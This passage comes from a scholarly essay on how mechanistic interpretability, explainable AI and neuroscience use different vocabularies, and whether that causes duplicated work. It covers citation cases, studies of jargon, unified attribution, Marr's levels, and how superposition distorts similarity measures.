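Only the last four rows, with a new name and no proper citation, fit the claim that vocabulary hid the earlier work. But in three of them the researchers either knew about the earlier work or had a clear pointer to it:

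- *Zoom In* refers to the disentanglement literature by name.
- One of the people who developed causal scrubbing later wrote that the team had been quite familiar with Geiger's work, thought their own was importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it.
- Zou and colleagues cited Burns and colleagues, whose paper uses the word "probe" throughout.

Concept extraction, the remaining case, best supports the vocabulary claim. MI researchers wrote about "features" and "dictionaries" where XAI researchers wrote about "concepts", so someone who searched for dictionary learning in language models could easily have missed ACE and CRAFT. But the rival account fits equally well, because the XAI researchers were explaining the labels of image classifiers while Cunningham's team was studying language models, and the two groups had little reason to read each other's papers.

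Personal connections may explain some of the citations that researchers did make. Belinkov, for example, belonged to both Meng's group and Vig's. But Goh, a co-author of *Zoom In*, knew Arora's work well, and the article still doesn't cite it.

Two of Casper's other examples don't belong in the table. He argued that working out what algorithm a network runs is much like program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a specification, and that MI researchers should expect the same difficulty in scaling up. That prediction may be good, but MI researchers hadn't published a method that duplicated one from program synthesis, and they had often compared their work to the closely related problem of reverse engineering a compiled program. Casper's other example was that detecting a deceptive model is almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a hidden behaviour planted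 in a network. He acknowledged that many safety researchers already knew this.

The test has two weaknesses, and both bias it towards the rival account. First, the cases come mostly from complaints and reviews, so someone had already noticed the similarity. If different names hide some duplicates completely, those duplicates are missing from the table. Second, most of the later works in the table are early papers by people who introduced or popularised a term, whereas the generational version of the claim is about their successors. Testing that version would require checking whether MI papers from 2024 onwards cite work on disentanglement or concept extraction less than the first MI papers did.

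The cases are therefore evidence against separate vocabularies being the main cause of the early omissions, but they don't show much about whether separate vocabularies made later omissions more likely.

### What studies of other sciences have measured

*Finding Cultural Holes* (Vilhena, Foster and colleagues, 2014) measured how much language differs between fields. The researchers grouped papers from the digital library JSTOR into fields by their citations, then counted how often each field used each phrase.

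*Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* (2019) explains their measure by imagining a writer in field *i* and a reader in field *j*. Each has a codebook suited to their own field, with short codes for common phrases and long codes for rare ones. In the best possible code, a phrase with probability *p* takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits. The efficiency of communication is

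*E*<sub>*ij*</sub> = [−Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*)] / [−Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*)],

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) is how often field *i* uses the phrase *x*. The top is the average length of the writer's phrases in the writer's own code, and the bottom is their average length in the reader's.

Suppose the writer's field uses only two terms, "superposition" and "neuron", equally often. Each takes 1 bit in the writer's code. The reader's field uses "neuron" half the time, "entanglement" three eighths of the time and "superposition" one eighth of the time. In the reader's code, "neuron" takes 1 bit and "superposition" takes 3, so the writer's terms average 2 bits instead of 1, and the efficiency is 1/2. The efficiency would be 1 if both fields used each term with the same frequency.

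Vilhena and colleagues found that communication becomes less efficient as fields get further apart in the citation network, but at different rates in different parts of science. Jargon divides the ecological sciences sharply, while the social sciences are relatively integrated. Since distance in citations doesn't fully determine distance in language, it should be possible to study their effects separately. The finding doesn't show whether fields first diverged in citations or in language.

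The measure also can't detect when two fields give the same word different meanings, as statisticians and MI researchers do with "feature". If both used the word equally often, it would count as perfectly efficient. *Words as Gatekeepers* (2022) deals with this by counting two kinds of jargon in abstracts: words specific to a discipline, and ordinary words with a discipline-specific meaning. In fields with very distinctive language, abstracts with more of either kind tended to have less interdisciplinary impact, as measured by the mix of subfields that cited them within five years. The relationship between jargon and total citations varied, and was positive in some fields.

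A term such as "superposition" could help a paper become well known among MI researchers while making it harder for outsiders to find. A high citation count therefore doesn't show that the paper's vocabulary did no harm.

In *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, Martínez and Mammola (2021) examined 21,486 articles on caves. Martínez told Firstpost that the subject attracts anthropologists, geologists, zoologists and ecologists, each with their own terminology. Papers with a larger proportion of jargon in the title and abstract received fewer citations.

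That paper's title makes a causal claim, but the result is a correlation. A paper full of specialised terms may be about a specialised topic that interests fewer people. The same problem affects the result on interdisciplinary impact. These studies make it plausible that jargon keeps readers out, but they don't show how much of the effect would disappear if authors chose plainer words.

Some research on teams looks at causation in the opposite direction. Burt and Reagans, in *Team talk*, used data from a laboratory experiment on communication networks and found that teams were prone to develop shared jargon as they became more efficient. So a separate vocabulary can be a by-product of close collaboration. Reagans, Burt and Liu, in *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance*, note that jargon can then strengthen cohesion inside the group and reinforce the boundary between insiders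 and outsiders. *Bridging Cultural Holes in Organizations* similarly treats people's contacts and their vocabularies as shaping each other.

If interpretability research works the same way, both accounts are partly right. MI's separate forums would have produced its vocabulary, which then made it harder for people to move between fields. This would also explain why the people who coined a term often knew the older literature, and why Casper was more worried about those who came later.

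### How much duplication should we expect anyway?

Some duplication would probably have happened even if everyone had used the same words. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that it is normal for several people to make the same discovery independently, because they draw on the same stock of knowledge and face the same problems. For example, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace shared a vocabulary, and both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population.

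Interpretability researchers were in a similar position. By 2019 anyone could record a network's activations, and methods for factorising a table of numbers were standard, so it isn't surprising that two groups applied these methods to activations. On Merton's view, we should ask whether separate vocabularies made duplication more common than usual or delayed people in noticing it. The delay seems easier to attribute to vocabulary, since two researchers who describe the same finding differently will have trouble recognising that it is the same.

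Researchers also commonly forget older work. *From Insights to Actions* (2024), a study of how interpretability research has influenced NLP, cites a finding that NLP researchers mostly cite papers no more than five years old. This might explain why someone would overlook brain-imaging work from 2003, but it doesn't explain most of the omissions in the table, which involve more recent work. Arora's work was four years old when *Zoom In* appeared, and ACE was four years old when Cunningham and colleagues published.

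Nobody appears to have published a citation analysis that covers MI, XAI and neuroscience together. *From Insights to Actions* comes closest, but it is about influence within NLP. Claims about how isolated the three fields are from each other therefore rest on individual cases and personal impressions, including those of Casper and of Saphra and Wiegreffe.

### In defence of renaming and repetition

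Several readers of Casper's post objected that he had treated reinvention as bad in itself. One argument was that people don't see all the consequences of what they already know, so restating it in a new way can help them find ones they had missed. For example, Joseph-Louis Lagrange and William Rowan Hamilton rewrote Newton's mechanics in other mathematical forms, which physicists later relied on to develop quantum mechanics.

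Another reader thought it was normal for groups to work on one idea under different names, and said the names can reflect real differences in interpretation. The reader added that, with hindsight, one can find an earlier, similar idea for almost any paper. To show that isolation had wasted effort, Casper would need an older paper that made the same points with similar experiments.

Replying as scasper, he agreed that reframing can be productive but said it isn't reliably so, and he saw no benefit in this case. Besides the missing citations, he objected that the articles on polysemantic neurons had started a line of research that was causing confusion and redundant work. He added that disentanglement researchers, unlike interpretability researchers in AI safety, had produced valuable methods for building networks that are easier to interpret in the first place.

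Casper is right that isolation harms research mainly by leaving methods unused, and that this matters much more than an uncited author's hurt feelings. But he understates the value of the new framing, which led Elhage and colleagues to ask about crowded representations when disentanglement researchers had little reason to. They also discussed disentanglement in the same paper, so they didn't need to be isolated from the older field to ask a new question.

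The examples from physics support the same distinction. Lagrange and Hamilton knew Newton's mechanics thoroughly, which is how they knew their versions were equivalent to it. Their success is a good reason to restate known ideas in new terms, but it doesn't justify being unaware of those ideas.

A second defence is that repeated work can serve as replication. We should have more confidence in a result if two groups reach it independently than if one copied the other's method and assumptions. Heap and colleagues, for instance, found a problem with automated interpretability scores in larger models that Bricken's group had already seen in a small one, which made the case against those scores much stronger.

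But repetition only counts as replication once somebody compares the results. If neither the second group nor any reader knows about both studies, the repetition doesn't increase anyone's confidence in the findings, and nobody notices if they conflict. Separate vocabularies make the comparison harder, so defending duplication as replication works best when someone has already identified the duplicate terms.

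### What evidence would separate the causes?

A better test would separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of community. One could collect pairs of papers on the same method, published around the same time, and record whether they use the same name for it and whether their authors publish in the same venues. If vocabulary is the main cause, authors should cite the other paper more often when the names match, even if the venues differ. If the communities are the main cause, shared venues should make more difference than shared names.

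Research on limnology, the study of inland waters, provides a model for half of this. Fontaneto, Martínez and colleagues compared papers from 1965 to 2020 that used the term "limnology" with papers on similar topics that used "lake ecology" or "hydrobiology". For interpretability, one could compare papers that call an activation swap "activation patching" with papers that call the same operation an "interchange intervention" or "causal mediation". The comparison would need to match papers by topic and venue, because authors choose their words partly to suit their audience.

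Changes in citations over time could also help separate the two explanations. *Toy Models of Superposition* explained to MI researchers in 2022 how their terms related to disentanglement and compressed sensing. If unfamiliar vocabulary had been the obstacle, later MI papers should have begun to cite those fields more, even while the communities still published separately. The ACL's change to its preprint policy affected venues but not vocabulary, so a rise in citations after it would support the view that separate venues were the obstacle. Both comparisons would need a control group, because the number of papers on language models was growing quickly throughout.

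Citations can't establish what people knew, as the omission from the causal scrubbing post shows. Researchers could ask authors which earlier work they had read, though memories may be unreliable after several years. An experiment could avoid that problem by giving newcomers a description of a method, telling some of them its MI name and others its XAI or NLP name, and comparing which earlier papers and known failures each group finds in an hour. A large difference would show that names alone can keep people from finding relevant work when they look for it, but not how often researchers look.

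## How can the vocabularies be translated, and does translation help?

Researchers who want to use another field's results have to work out which of its terms and methods correspond to their own. Some recent papers try to make this easier by showing that methods from different fields have the same mathematical form. Others borrow neuroscientists' standards for a complete explanation or try to settle what each kind of experiment can establish.

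### One formula for three kinds of attribution

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) starts from three kinds of attribution: to inputs, to training data and to internal components. Each gives every item a score for a particular output. The methods compute these scores by removing or changing items, using gradients, or fitting a simple linear model.

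In the removal methods, an item's score is the output with everything in place minus the output without that item. Suppose a model predicts a house's price by multiplying its size by a weight, and someone trains it on two houses of size 1 with prices of 2 and 4. Least squares gives a weight of 3, so the model predicts 6 for a house of size 2. Setting the size to zero lowers the prediction by 6, so that input's score is 6. Retraining without the house priced at 4 lowers the weight to 2 and the prediction to 4, so that house's score is 2. Both scores use the same formula, but only the second requires training a new model, which is why data attribution takes so much computation.

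In all three settings, removing one item at a time underestimates the importance of redundant items. If either of two attention heads is enough to raise the logit difference from 0 to 4, removing just one changes nothing, so both heads score 0. Similarly, a document can score too low if the training data contains a second copy of it, as can a mention of a name if the prompt contains another.

One remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an item's contribution over every possible order of adding the items. Whichever head is added first contributes 4 and the other contributes 0, so each head has a Shapley value of 2. The number of combinations doubles with each extra item, so in practice researchers have to approximate the average.

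Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised this approach for input features in 2017. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied it to both training data, in 2019, and neurons, in 2020. The failure, its cause and the remedy all carried over from one kind of attribution to another years before anyone proposed the unified framework.

Zhang and colleagues hope to encourage more such transfers with a table of techniques, in which an empty cell marks a technique that one kind of attribution lacks. For example, the table lists methods based on second derivatives for inputs and training data, but none for components. Attribution patching, a method for components, uses only the first derivative. If the logit difference is *f*(*a*) = −2 + 0.75*a*² and a patch moves *a* from 0 to 2, the true effect is 3, but attribution patching estimates zero because the first derivative at 0 is zero. The second derivative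 is 1.5, so adding the second-order term gives ½ × 1.5 × 2² = 3, the true effect. But in the earlier example, *f*(*a*) = −2 + 3 × ReLU(*a* − 1), both derivatives are zero at 0, so the corrected method still misses an effect of 3. Filling an empty cell may therefore give a better method without fixing the most important failure.

The framework also leaves out a large part of MI. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs don't fit their three techniques. An SAE produces candidate components that an attribution method would then score, and Fel's unified account of concept extraction better describes how to find these components.

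### Levels of explanation from neuroscience

David Marr's framework separates three levels of explanation. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from right to left and carry. At the implementation level, it does this with gears or silicon.

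Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, use a version with four levels to criticise a common habit in MI, which is to find a component that affects a behaviour and call it the mechanism. They work through the example of a language model recalling facts:

1. The task is to complete a triple such as (France, capital, ?) from a defined set of facts.
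2. A possible algorithm boosts words associated with the subject, words associated with the relation, and words associated with the two together, then picks the word with the highest total. "France" might add 2 to "Paris" and 3 to "euro", "capital" might add 2 to "Paris" and 2 to "Rome", and the pair might add 1 to "Paris". "Paris" wins with 5.
3. The basic operation could be a key–value memory, in which a "key" vector detects a pattern and its paired "value" vector adds associated information.
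4. The model could implement this memory in its MLP layers, the layers that process each token separately, with keys in the first weight matrix and values in the second.

This yields predictions that can fail. Some keys should respond strongly to "France", and the paired values should promote French attributes. An untrained model shouldn't show the same pattern. Vilas and colleagues also ask researchers to consider how likely their method would be to reveal a mechanism's absence, which philosophers of science call severe testing.

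Researchers had located factual information in a model's middle MLP layers, but a later study found that this didn't reliably show where to edit a fact. Vilas and colleagues argue that a fuller account of what the layers do might have predicted the right edit, though they don't demonstrate this.

The same difference between a network and a brain can also be placed at different levels. Many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely more on shape. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* points out that one could describe such a classifier as recognising objects by their texture, so that it shares our task but uses a different algorithm. One could equally say that its task is to recognise textures, so that it differs from us at the computational level. Two researchers could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the network and the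 brain perform the same task.

Marr's levels specify what a finished explanation should contain, but they give little help in guessing the algorithm, and people usually train a network because they don't know an algorithm for the task.

### One neuron and six questions

Hu and colleagues take a more modest approach. They offer five principles about what a result supports, and a preliminary one about measurement, without asking the fields to share a formalism or a set of levels. Shi and colleagues describe a finding that is a useful test case.

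In 2023 Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for more than a hundred properties in the Pythia language models, using probes that could read only a few neurons at a time. In the middle layers they found single neurons that detected French text. Removing one such neuron increased the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

The preliminary principle is to ask how far the result depends on the method. A probe limited to one neuron will always return a neuron, even if French is easier to read from a direction spread across the whole layer. How much the loss increases also depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation.

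The remaining principles lead to more specific questions:

1. **Is the neuron the right unit?** The team would need to compare it with other units, such as directions or groups of neurons. In early layers, single neurons that detected a compound word also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the sum of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested.
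2. **Does the model use the information?** In the small model it does, to some extent. In the large one, the neuron may hardly matter, or other neurons may compensate for its loss.
3. **What does the neuron do?** It could make French words more likely or English words less likely. Removing it would increase the loss on French text either way, so the researcher would have to measure which words' scores change.
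4. **How does it work with other parts?** One could remove several French-detecting neurons separately and then together. A joint effect much larger than the sum of the separate ones would suggest that they back each other up.
5. **What stays the same across models?** The neuron's importance clearly doesn't. An explanation in terms of a group of neurons might hold for both sizes, but somebody would have to test it.

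The evidence supports the claim that the small model has a neuron that detects French and contributes to the model's predictions. It doesn't support calling this neuron "the French circuit" or assuming that the large model handles French the same way.

This approach is easier to use across fields than the other two because a physiologist could ask all six questions about a cell without first agreeing on what "feature" means. It is also the least specific. Hu and colleagues set no thresholds, so two people could apply the principles and disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. For example, they cite Gerasimov's SAEs as a case in which individual directions are unstable but the subspace is reproducible. However, that subspace takes up so much of the layer that the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

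### Which terms translate

In the table, "same" means that the two terms describe the same object or calculation. "Special case" means that the first term is narrower than the second.

| Terms | Relation | The translation fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe; linear decoder in neuroscience | Same | "Decoder" means the part of an autoencoder that rebuilds its input |
| Concept activation vector; weight vector of a linear probe | Same | Someone computes the direction as a difference between averages |
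| Activation patching; natural indirect effect | Same | The patch puts a corrupted value into a clean run |
| Polysemantic unit; entangled unit | Same | Features outnumber units, so no choice of axes can separate them |
| Sparse autoencoder; dictionary learning | Special case | The claim is about what the network uses |
| Superposition in MI; distributed code | Special case | The code has a dimension for every feature |
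| Gradient times input; attribution patching | Special case | The comparison value isn't zero |
| Polysemanticity; mixed selectivity | Analogy | The claim is about the dimension of a population's activity |
| Ablation; lesion | Analogy | The damaged system can relearn |
| Steering; microstimulation | Analogy | Side effects matter |
| Feature in MI; feature in statistics | Collision | The network computes the property from several inputs |
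| Circuit in MI; circuit in neuroscience | Collision | Nobody has tested what the connected cells do |
| Encoder in machine learning; encoding model in neuroscience | Collision | The encoder belongs to an SAE |

The last row is especially confusing because the two fields use "encode" and "decode" in opposite senses. An SAE's encoder turns activity into amounts of features, which neuroscientists would call decoding. Its decoder predicts activity from those amounts, which is what an encoding model does in neuroscience.

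*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* describes encoding models as comparatively rare in interpretability and recommends them for measuring how much of a layer's activity the known features leave unexplained. SAE researchers already report this whenever they give the variance an SAE explains. But an SAE learns its own features, while a neuroscientist's encoding model usually starts with named properties of the stimulus. Comparing the two methods therefore narrows the advice to the part not yet in use, which is to build a model from properties such as part of speech or sentence length and measure what it fails to predict.

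### Identical features that look different

The clearest new result from combining the fields comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that superposition can lower the similarity score of two systems even when their features are identical. The score comes from representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures how similarly each system responds to the two stimuli in each pair, then correlates these measurements across the two systems.

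Four objects and two units are enough to see why this happens. Suppose network A has the activations

*h*<sub>1</sub> = dog − car and *h*<sub>2</sub> = tree − boat,

while network B has

*h*<sub>1</sub> = dog − tree and *h*<sub>2</sub> = car − boat.

If each picture contains one object, a ReLU readout can identify it perfectly from either network. Multiplying two responses unit by unit and adding the products measures their similarity. In network A, the similarity is −1 for dog and car and for tree and boat, and 0 for the other four pairs. In network B, it is −1 for dog and tree and for car and boat, and 0 for the other four. The correlation between the two networks' six similarities is −0.5.

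Network C is the same as A except that it ignores boats, so *h*<sub>2</sub> = tree. Its only non-zero similarity is −1 for dog and car, and its RSA score with A is 0.63. By this measure, A is more similar to a network that lacks one of A's features than to a network that has them all.

For a large set of inputs on which the features vary independently, with mean zero and variance one, Liu and colleagues derive the score from the directions alone. If the columns of *W* are a network's feature directions, the table *G* = *W*<sup>T</sup>*W* records how much each pair of directions overlaps. The score for networks A and B is approximately

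Σ *G*<sup>A</sup><sub>*ij*</sub> *G*<sup>B</sup><sub>*ij*</sub> / √[Σ(*G*<sup>A</sup><sub>*ij*</sub>)² × Σ(*G*<sup>B</sup><sub>*ij*</sub>)²],

where the sums run over all pairs *i*, *j*. In the example this is 4/8, or 0.5. The score is higher than with the four single-object pictures but still far below 1. The same formula applies to linear centred kernel alignment, a popular way to compare artificial networks. Scores based on predicting one system's activity from the other's with linear regression fall in a similar way.

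Liu and colleagues largely undid the effect in simulations by using SAEs to recover the features and then comparing systems by those features. The scores came close to 1 when the SAEs were trained using the true features, and somewhat less close when they were trained on the activity alone. This worked as long as the systems had enough units for the features to be recoverable.

Their evidence from real networks is weaker. They compared pairs of trained image models, and in most cases the SAE codes of one model predicted the other's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. However, they had trained the SAEs jointly, so that each model's codes also had to reconstruct the other model's activations, and the codes had twice as many dimensions as the activations. Either the joint training or the extra dimensions could improve the predictions without any superposition in the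 models.

### What this would mean for brain recordings

If brains use superposition, a low RSA score between two animals, or between an animal and a network, would not show that they represent different things. Rankings of models by their similarity to the brain would also be unreliable. If the widest of ten image models scores as most similar to visual cortex, it may have more brain-like features, or it may just compress its features less. Liu and colleagues suggest compression as a possible reason larger models tend to score higher.

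The recording method could produce the same problem even if brains don't use superposition. If every neuron represented a single feature, a voxel would still mix signals from many neurons, so features that don't overlap in the brain could overlap in the data.

The effect may also be small in some areas. The formula gives low scores when two systems arrange their features differently, but Liu and colleagues note that some kinds of tuning, including responses to edges and faces, are strikingly similar across individuals and species. If two brains assign such features to dedicated neurons, their scores would not be lowered in this way.

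They tested only artificial networks. Repeating the analysis on a brain would require an SAE that works on neural recordings, which are noisy and contain far fewer responses than the billions of activation vectors used to train large SAEs. Until that is done, the result is a good reason to be cautious about low RSA scores, but not to discard published comparisons.

### Are researchers using the unifying papers?

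Citations of the framework by Vilas and colleagues are easy to find, but the clearest come from other proposals. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* mentions it as concurrent work, so two groups recommended Marr's levels to the same audience within months of each other. Zhang and colleagues list it among earlier surveys. Hu and colleagues cite it as a high-level framework but say that a general logic for mechanistic claims is still missing.

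None of these citations shows that the framework changed an experiment. Better evidence would be a study that specified all four levels in advance and rejected an algorithm as a result. The attribution proposal would have better support if someone developed a method to fill an empty cell and it outperformed existing methods.

The RSA result came about differently. A team from neuroscience institutions and Anthropic applied compressed sensing to a measure that neuroscientists already used. Bhalla's team needed to group SAE directions, so they borrowed a method for analysing neurons. These cases suggest that translation helps most when someone has a specific problem and knows both fields well enough to recognise a tool for it. A general framework might help more people do this, but there is little evidence so far that it does.

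### False equivalence and borrowed reputations

A translation can also make methods look more alike than they are. Zhang and colleagues give "tracking and aggregating results along paths" as an idea shared by all three kinds of attribution. In integrated gradients, the path is a line between two inputs. In TracIn, a method for data attribution, it is the sequence of weights a model passes through during training. In path patching, it is a route through the network's components. The first two methods add up small changes along a curve, so they share some mathematics. Path patching replaces activations along a connection and does not add up such changes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions differ, but "path" is a collision by the standard of the table above.

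Equating polysemanticity with mixed selectivity could be more misleading, because someone might then assume that a language model's polysemantic units have the flexibility that neuroscientists attribute to non-linear mixed selectivity.

A borrowed term's reputation can also affect how much readers trust a result. Neuroscientists give special weight to a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs only one ability and damage to another part impairs only a different one. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* recommends it as stronger evidence of separate functions than a single dissociation. But Jonas and Kording's "Donkey Kong transistors" and their counterparts for other games formed a misleading double dissociation. If an MI researcher finds the same pattern in a network and calls it a double dissociation, readers may trust the result more than the experiment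 justifies.

A bad reputation can transfer just as easily. Someone who dismisses attribution patching as "just saliency" blames it for a failure that plain gradient maps don't share. They may also overlook its real weakness, which is that it misses components where the gradient is zero.
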